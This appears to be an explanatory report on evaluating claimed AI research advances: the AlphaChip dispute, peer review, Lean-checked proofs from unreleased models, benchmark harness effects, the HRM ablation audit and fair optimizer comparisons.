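*Nature* also reviewed a 2021 paper in which researchers at Google described an AI system for arranging the large components of a computer chip, such as blocks of memory. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. The system, later called AlphaChip, learned by trying layouts and receiving a score for each. Most of the evidence came from Google's own chip designs, which outsiders could not see.

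Google released code in 2022. The next year, a group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng reported that it could not reproduce the claimed advantage. Markov (2023), a chip-design specialist, combined this work with an unpublished study done at Google and argued that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that improves a layout through many small random changes. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper and began an investigation. A commentary published alongside the paper was retracted by its author.

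Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google's side in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting mainly that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first. They compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also said the critics had used too little computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated kinds of chip. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) reports new tests run to answer these objections.

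| | Google's 2021 paper | Critics' first test | Critics' later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 chip blocks | None | Started from a pre-trained model released by Google |
| Processes gathering training experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Length of training | Not in dispute | Too short, according to Google | Up to twice the length suggested in Google's code |
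| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

The later results were mixed. Across nine combinations of design and chip technology, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip did better on a measure of timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts did better overall in five of six cases. AlphaChip also used far more computing time, with one design taking about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human experts remain superior, which is fair on computing time but too simple on layout quality.

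Goldie and colleagues say that a separate team at Google reproduced the results with the original code and then with a new implementation, and that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its chips. They also say that *Nature*'s second review found "little that actually needs correcting". The journal removed its warning in 2024 and published their addendum. The critics answer that, as of November 2025, neither the data nor the code was fully available.

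Both sides have interests at stake. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work. They point out that Markov worked for a company selling competing software and had co-written the unpublished Google study he relied on. Kahng was the senior author of an earlier layout method that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat.

Two rounds of review at a leading journal did not settle the dispute over AlphaChip, because the two sides disagree about what results the method produces when it is run. The critics have tested it on public designs, while Google's strongest results are on private ones, so both sides could be reporting accurately. To settle it, outsiders would need to run AlphaChip and its rivals on the same modern designs, with settings both sides had approved beforehand.

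### Should review before publication be abolished?

The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright think journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021), they propose that scientists put their papers online as soon as they consider them ready. Other scientists could comment, authors could post corrected versions, and journals would review published papers and collect the ones they recommend. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this.

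They argue that this would let scientists share results sooner and decide for themselves how much time to spend reviewing. Careers would depend less on the verdict of an editor and two or three reviewers, and more on whether other scientists eventually found the work useful.

Their case also depends on evidence that review does little to keep out bad work. Reviewers often disagree, prestigious journals retract more papers than others, and well-known frauds have passed review with no sign that the reviewers were careless. They quote a criminologist who explains that "reading a paper is neither a replication nor a lie-detecting device".

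Heesen and Bright are less sure about two possible drawbacks. Journalists and officials use peer review as a guarantee that at least one fairly disinterested expert has found the work worth publishing. Review also helps unknown scientists get attention, and without it readers might look only at papers by famous people. Heesen and Bright think review after publication could provide a better guarantee, but they admit there is not enough evidence on either point.

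*Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, a published reply, objects that they ignored the cost of changing the system and some ways in which reviewing before publication avoids bias. For example, a reviewer who gets an anonymous manuscript is less likely to be swayed by the author's reputation than one who reads the paper after it has become famous. Dan Elton is more moderate. In *A Defense of Peer Review*, he accepts that plenty of bad science gets through, but would rather strengthen the system than replace it.

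Heesen and Bright judge the two systems only by how efficiently they produce knowledge. That standard is reasonable for most research, but it leaves out the harm a published method might do. Reviewers who first see a dangerous method after publication cannot stop it from spreading.

### What a favourable review is worth

Reviewers are best placed to catch errors visible in the manuscript, such as conclusions that go beyond the evidence, missing comparisons, overlooked earlier work and, if someone follows the proof closely, faulty steps in a proof. They are unlikely to notice a programming bug, test questions in the training data, unreported failed runs or invented results that look plausible.

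A favourable review should change the funder's mind only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the team's theory is false because of one major error in the manuscript, and each of three reviewers independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding it, about the rate in the BMJ experiment. All three will miss it 34 per cent of the time. If a true theory always passed, a favourable review would multiply the odds that the theory is true by about 2.9, raising a 0.1 per cent chance to about 0.3 per cent. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors and true theories don't always pass.

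A claim can also deserve belief without passing review. People had good evidence of what R1 could do before *Nature* published the paper, and software can check a formal proof before any referee reads it. Rejection is also weak evidence against a claim, since more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues.

The reviewers' reasons are more useful to the funder than their verdict. If one reviewer finds that a central step in the argument is invalid, that matters even if the other two recommended the paper. The funder should read the full reports and ask each reviewer which parts they checked and which they took on trust. It would also help to ask them specific questions, such as whether the theory predicts anything that existing methods do not, and what precaution the safety claim depends on.

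Such a review would cost very little compared with $500 million, and it could settle the question if the argument fails. If the argument holds up, the funder still has to test whether the method works in practice.

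## Checking results produced by an unreleased model

The five researchers might offer the funder a result instead of a manuscript. Suppose they have trained a small model according to their theory, and the model has proved a famous conjecture. They will publish the proof but keep the model private. AI companies made several announcements like this in 2026. In each, the company claimed that the result was correct and that the model had produced it as described. The second claim covers how much people helped, how many other attempts failed, and whether the ideas came from someone else's work.

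A result can be correct even if the account of its origin is wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom marks a problem as open when he himself doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Exposing the mistake required knowing where the solutions came from, which checking the mathematics would not have shown.

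### OpenAI's First Proof attempts

First Proof is a challenge in which leading mathematicians set research problems they have already solved. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the first ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February 2026. Six days later, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct. Even with full access to the model, the company had misjudged its proof for problem 2, which it thought was probably correct until it read the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

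The models' confidence also didn't indicate whether their proofs were correct. Scientific American reports that when the organisers tested AI systems themselves, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

OpenAI said its model worked with "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, or asked it to clarify a proof after experts commented. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that the project's rules strictly forbade such help. A proof produced this way can still be correct, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. For the next set of ten problems, the organisers ran all the tests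 themselves and recruited 30 mathematicians to help grade the solutions.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Because human reviewers miss many errors, mathematicians increasingly want a version of an important proof that a computer can check. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how it works. An author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Because the kernel could have a bug, programmers have written versions in several languages, which are unlikely to all share the same bug.

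A successful check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms the code uses. This holds no matter who wrote the code, so even an unreliable AI model can produce a reliable proof. But people still have some work to do after the check.

Someone who knows the subject has to check that the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, matches the real problem. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. If the code wrongly defined the zeta function as something that never equals zero, there would be no such points, and the statement would be true but worthless. Lean would still accept the proof. Reading the statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading the proof.

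Anyone checking a Lean proof also has to look for unproved assumptions. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add new axioms. An author could even add the conjecture itself as an axiom and prove it in one line. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so this is usually quick to check.

If there is also a written paper, people have to check whether it gives the same argument as the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two can differ. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. Astra found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, but the written proof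 was still wrong.

An AI system translating a proof can easily produce such mismatches because it can keep revising the code until Lean accepts it. It may repair an error in the proof or switch to a different argument, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the original text. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out an infallible automatic translator for all texts, but experts can still compare one paper with one piece of code.

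### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million for solving each one.

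On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased model had proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations. The company published a paper and Lean code. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a proof with an outside force met the terms of the prize. It seems to, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force in the two versions that ask for a proof of breakdown, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled".

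On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues reported two differences between the paper and the Lean code. First, the paper bounds a solution and its derivatives using four extra derivatives of the input, but the code needs five, so its result is weaker. Second, the code bounds the effect of pressure differently and uses a different method to do so. Neither difference invalidates the Lean proof. Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

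The Lean check gives no assurance that the paper is correct, so mathematicians who want to use one of the paper's intermediate results have to check that result themselves. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong.

The code shows even less about how the model reached its result. OpenAI says about 10,000 agents, which were copies of the model, took roughly 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used another AI tool to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them on. By this account, the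 agents did the mathematics and people managed the search, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the proof.

### The dispute over credit

OpenAI started the project on 1 September after hearing an exaggerated rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI said its effort cost "millions of dollars". Even an inaccurate rumour can lead a rival to spend that much, which is a risk for a team that hopes to keep a dangerous result secret.

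Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on the pair's work, including drafts they had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI answered that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the work before the pair released it. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI went further after an internal investigation, which outsiders have no way to check, and ruled out any influence on its model from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex.

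Comparing the proofs doesn't settle whether OpenAI borrowed the pair's idea. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Even if the proofs were very similar, both groups could have chosen the same promising approach. OpenAI offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used, which could reveal what its staff told the agents but not what the model had learned in training.

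Selection also makes such announcements harder to interpret. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, but according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), the company had asked a model to try about 4,000 problems. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean catches errors, but three cases are too few to show how much it helps.

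### Five physicists and the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October and released its model's proofs for two of them. It did not release the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium problem on this theory, mathematicians have to prove both that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it predicts no massless particles, a property called the mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

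The model had written this proof by 9 September. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a critical blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, carries OpenAI's statement that it delayed the announcement because of the work's length and complexity, until it finished the Lean version on 16 October. OpenAI then gave the proof to a committee of physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov as the other members. Jaffe was especially well placed to judge whether OpenAI had proved the right statement, because he wrote the description of the problem with the physicist Edward Witten. He also helped found the Clay Institute, as the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) notes.

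On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint reports that the physicists had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but withheld the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

Another post on the Columbia blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves the wrong kind of existence. Jaffe and Witten's description excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but it may reveal little about the limit itself. A reader of the blog pointed out that the limit might be a theory in which particles never interact, reached by a complicated route.

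Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", and Jaffe belonged to the committee that approved it. Their opinions matter, but they don't resolve the objection about the wording. Checking the proof in Lean can't resolve it either, because the two sides disagree about which statement OpenAI needed to prove.

OpenAI's announcement also went well beyond what the committee had approved. It claimed, among other things, a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. After the release, the blogger objected that the material had no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee's assessments of this other material are highly incomplete.

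By 26 November the committee had released the full 1,147 pages, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". It defended the delay, saying it was responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it. A reader of the blog replied that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the secrecy only prevented critics from challenging it. The objection is fair, because if accuracy was the reason for waiting, OpenAI could have delayed the announcement too.

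Keeping the written proof secret after 10 November achieved little. The blog reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into written explanations. A team that considers its argument dangerous therefore cannot expect it to stay secret once the Lean code is public, and would need to have the code checked in confidence.

### The Riemann proof and the November claims

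The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, determines how far the number of primes can differ from the best-known estimate. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. He said the work had produced more than 250,000 pages, that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he did not yet fully understand the argument.

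Mathematicians and programmers began checking the code immediately. The table combines accounts from Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

| Possible problem | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and ran them through Lean's kernel without finding an error |
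| The kernel has a bug | Several independent checkers also accepted the proof |
| Malicious code interferes with the check | Checkers examined an exported copy that could not run any code |
| The statement is wrong | They confirmed that it matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms |

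On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Both organisations have an interest in Lean's reputation, but others obtained the same result. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, like Sutherland, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

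On 25 November, Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside the teams had yet reported confirming that the formal statements matched the real problems. For the Riemann hypothesis this was already out of date, because the certification on 21 November covered the statement as well as the proof. The same article quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof is correct.

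The report was right about a second claim from 20 November. Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper arguing that the speed of a fluid can become infinite without any outside force, a question OpenAI's September proof had left open. One important step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released as of 25 November, so nobody else could fully check the result.

Evidence about Claude's part in the Riemann proof comes mainly from Alpöge. He gave up some credit by saying that Claude had outpaced him, which makes his account more believable, but the story also benefits his employer. His note appeared the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he anticipated a cynical explanation for the timing and called it wrong. His motives don't affect whether the proof is valid, but they matter to an investor who treats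 the proof as a measure of Claude's ability.

### The Clay Institute's slower standard

The Clay Institute will not consider a solution for the prize until it has been published in a qualifying outlet for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Alpöge hasn't published a conventional paper, so the Riemann proof cannot qualify before late 2028. On 22 November, the day after the certification, Clay's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize for its Navier–Stokes proof, and Clay has promised a "deliberately unhurried" review of that result.

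Two years is longer than it should take to confirm that code compiles, but the delay gives mathematicians time to argue about whether the formal statement is the right one, as they are doing over Yang–Mills, and to understand the proof well enough to use its ideas. A funder who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can act sooner, but one who wants to build on the method behind it needs someone who understands that method.

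Many mathematicians think the companies have neglected this part of the work. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, they complained about nearly unreadable papers and companies that keep the details of results secret. They warned that this made needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress, Hindustan Times reports. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said the laboratories were doing only one part of the job. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results had also called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills proof.

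Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, arguing that Alpöge had found a proof without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense, and that the work of understanding it could now begin. Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly. Calegari has the better case on checking, because others could test the code within a day and can now look for a simpler proof.

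### Two scores for the same model

Outsiders can learn more about a model by testing it themselves. ARC Prize, an organisation that measures AI systems, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

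The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and controls what information it keeps between turns. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before answering.

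| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the Provider Adapter run cost less.

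Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is the right choice for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. OpenAI had argued for this kind of test in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's settings, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public scoreboard had got past the first.

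Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra had scored 62.7 per cent. Astra was still far ahead, but the comparison exaggerated its lead.

ARC Prize chose the games and ran the tests, so OpenAI could not show only its best attempts, although it could do so with a proof. The funder could ask for a similar test of the five researchers' small model. A Lean proof would be less useful, because Lean could confirm that the conclusion of a theorem about learning followed from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions held when someone trained a real model.

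An excellent test score would not show that the theory was responsible for it, because the team might have used better data or more computing power than its rivals. Checking this would require training two models that differ only in whether they use the theory, and comparing the results.

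## Testing a theory with a working simulation

To compare a model that uses the team's theory with one that doesn't, somebody has to turn the theory into a running program. The attempt will expose any step that nobody knows how to carry out.

### Why AI researchers ask for programs

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), the Turing Award lecture by two founders of AI research, makes the classic argument that every new program is an experiment. A programmer can also read the code to see why the program behaved as it did, so a few runs may be enough. The lecture's example is a theorem-proving program that gets lost among too many possible steps. Reading the code alongside a few runs reveals this flaw, so nobody needs to build a hundred copies to establish it statistically.

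That confidence is less justified for modern AI. A programmer can read the code that trains a neural network, but the finished network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can find a flaw just by reading those numbers. Testers therefore have to rely more on repeated runs and controlled comparisons.

Newell and Simon's own theory was also hard to test with a small program. Their empirical hypothesis was that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has everything necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. But by "sufficient" they meant that any such system could be organised to be intelligent if it were large enough, so its defenders could always say that a failed program was too small. The five researchers could say the same about a failed pilot, so before the test the funder should ask them for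 at least one prediction that a small model could prove wrong.

In the same year, McDermott (1976) complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that many AI programs showed less than their descriptions implied. He was proud of the field's willingness to explore weird ideas, but he ridiculed what he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott's remedy, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a web page on the idea, was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it understood anything.

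Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) makes the same complaint about tests. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension, so a high score sounds like proof of the skill. The funder can apply McDermott's remedy by asking the team to describe its program and tests without words that describe human thought.

McDermott also criticised programs that exist only on paper. Paine (2009), in a blog post also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarises McDermott's story of a researcher who builds version I, identifies its shortcomings, and then behaves as if version II were already written. This discourages further research because the problem seems solved. If the team's theory has five parts and the program contains three of them, the program's success supports at most those three.

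### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the program correctly implements the theory, and validate it by checking that the theory fits the world. The team could begin verification with problems simple enough to work out the theory's predictions by hand, and check that the program gives the same answers. A program can pass every such check and still implement a false theory. It can also produce impressive results because of a bug, such as one that gives the model access to the test answers.

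Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that "verification" and "validation" are too strong as terms for testing computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry. Officials use these models to judge, among other things, whether a site for nuclear waste will be safe. They held that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the system can affect the answer. A model of a real place is open because it depends on measurements that are never complete and on extra assumptions, such as treating slow chemical reactions as if they had already finished.

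If the model's prediction fails, the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong, and the modellers may be unable to tell which. If the prediction succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, or a quite different model might have fitted the data equally well. A successful prediction therefore only partly confirms a model. Confidence should grow with the number and variety of successes, but they never prove the model correct.

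Rykiel (1996) reviewed the dispute over validation in ecology and found that some modellers thought models could be validated, while others thought they could only be shown to be wrong. Much of the disagreement depends on how strictly "validated" is defined. The International Atomic Energy Agency had defined a validated model as a good representation of the processes in a real system, which Oreskes and colleagues thought nobody could establish. SCEC's *Inference Spiral of System Science*, a set of slides from earthquake researchers, asks only for a model credible enough to use in forecasting, and says that this doesn't make the model true. The funder needs validation in this weaker sense, for a stated purpose and a stated range of model sizes.

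Oreskes and colleagues suggest in passing that their argument also covers many AI models, but it applies only partly to the team's pilot. A computer model of an aquifer only describes the aquifer, whereas a small network trained according to the theory is a real AI system, so testing it shows directly what the method does at that size. The argument does apply when the funder uses the small network to predict how one a thousand times larger will behave.

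Hydrologists have long had a similar problem with scale. They measure rock properties in small samples but need values for blocks metres or kilometres across, and they usually don't know how the two are related. Their forecasts have often been poor even when their models matched past data well. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that later checked such forecasts, and none of the models had predicted accurately.

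### How to run a fair test

The team should write down specific predictions before anyone runs the program. For example, it could predict that a model with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) will match the standard method's loss with a fifth of the data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A prediction like "the new method will do better" is too vague. The team should also say what result would count against the theory. Otherwise it can later blame a failure on the data or the size of the model.

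The standard method has to be tuned as carefully as the new one, with the same budget. Tuning means finding good hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the model. If a team spends weeks finding good settings for its own method but copies the rival's from an old paper, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. Ideally, someone who believes in the standard method should tune it.

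If the new method performs better, the testers have to find out why. They run an ablation, which means removing or replacing one component at a time while keeping everything else the same. If removing the component that the theory is about hardly changes the score, the theory does not explain the result.

The final score should come from problems that neither the model nor the team has seen. Oreskes and colleagues describe how some hydrologists divide their measurements into two parts, tune the model on one and check it on the other. The check usually goes badly, so they adjust the model to fit the second part too, which then no longer provides an independent test. An AI team has the same problem when it tries fifty versions of a program on the same hidden test and keeps the best, even if it never sees the questions.

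Chance also affects the result, because a network starts from random numbers and usually reads its training data in random order. The testers should repeat each run with several random seeds, the values that fix these choices, and check whether the gap between the methods is larger than the variation within each one. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares optimizers, the rules that training uses to adjust a model's parameters. On a model of 124 million parameters, the standard optimizer, AdamW, reached a loss of 3.370 ± 0.009, and Shampoo reached 3.379 ± 0.006. These margins overlap, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. A third optimizer, SOAP, clearly improved on both with a loss of 3.305 ± 0.009.

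Finally, outsiders should run the program themselves, and preferably change it, because they are more likely than the team to try an ablation that would count against the theory. The team could allow this in confidence, on its own computers if necessary.

### Which component produced the score

In June 2025, Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published a model that seemed to support a new theory of reasoning. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had only 27 million parameters and was trained on only about 1,000 tasks, but its developers reported a score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this test shows a few example grids before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The developers credited HRM's design, which they said was inspired by the brain. One module plans slowly while another works quickly on the details.

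ARC Prize, which maintains the test, ran the released program on 100 hidden puzzles. HRM scored 32 per cent, at a cost of $148.50 (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025). ARC Prize considered this impressive for such a small model, though not the best score at the time. It thought the nine-point drop was on the high side of normal, and that a model fitted too closely to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10 per cent or less. With only 100 puzzles, the hidden score has a standard error of nearly five points. HRM scored 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

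ARC Prize then looked for what produced the score. Besides its two modules, HRM has an outer loop, which feeds each answer back into the model for another attempt. It also trains on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle, and chooses its final answer by a vote among its answers to these copies.

| What ARC Prize changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replaced the two modules with a transformer, the standard design for language models, of the same size | Came within about 5 points of HRM |
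| Allowed the model to revise its answer once instead of not at all | Rose by 13 points |
| Used eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Doubled |
| Removed 560 extra training tasks and trained only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles | Fell from 41 to 31 per cent |
| Made 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Stayed close to the maximum |

The two modules, which the theory was about, made little difference, even though the comparison somewhat favored them. ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer, and HRM used more computation. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, which the original paper had described only briefly. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained to revise its answers scored more than 15 points higher even when it had only one attempt at the test.

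Removing the extra tasks shows that HRM learned mostly from the examples for the puzzles it would later be tested on. This was legitimate, because the answers it had to produce were not in the training data. But HRM identifies each puzzle by a label used in training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training. McDermott would have objected to the word "reasoning" in its name, which suggests something more general.

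Most of the capability claim therefore survived the audit, but the explanation did not. A funder who had believed the explanation might have spent a fortune on a bigger planner and worker. Later work supports the audit. ARC Prize gave its 2025 best paper award to the Tiny Recursive Model, which still refines its answer repeatedly but uses one network instead of two modules. With about 7 million parameters, it reaches about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) raised the same question about this model: how much of its score came from its design, and how much from extra computation during the test or assumptions suited to these particular puzzles?

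Outsiders could do all this because Sapient had released its code. ARC Prize requires solutions of this kind to have released code, and it published its modified version of Sapient's code so that others could check the audit. The five researchers' secret program would not qualify, so the funder would have to arrange a similar but confidential audit.

### Claimed speed-ups after fair tuning

A new optimizer promises the same model for less data and computation, which is a, smaller version of the kind of advance the five researchers claim. Since AdamW became the standard, researchers have published many alternatives that they say train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few companies have adopted them. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of these against AdamW to see whether the gains were real.

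They defined speed-up by how much data each optimizer needs to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 1.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and another optimizer needs 1 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. They tuned every optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopping when no change did. They tuned models of up to about 520 million parameters this way and used the results to predict good settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters.

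Much of the claimed advantage came from poor tuning of AdamW. Many earlier papers had copied its settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A paper that used the old recipe for comparison could therefore report a twofold speed-up for an optimizer that was no better than AdamW. After fair tuning, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

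Giving every optimizer the same settings can make a comparison unfair, because their best settings can differ. Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for a similar optimizer called Lion. Stopping training early can also mislead, because the learning rate is usually reduced gradually at the end, and the optimizer that was ahead can fall behind during this stage.

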